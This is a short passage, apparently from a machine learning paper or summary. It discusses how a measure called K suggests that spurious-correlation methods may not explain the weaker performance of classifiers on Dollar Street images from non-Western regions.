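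K can also help a user avoid the wrong remedy. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, and earlier work found that classifiers do much worse on pictures from non-Western regions. Dollar Street's K is low, and Bell and colleagues question whether methods against spurious correlations are the right way to close the gap between regions, even though the unfamiliar homes behind the objects may seem a natural explanation for it.
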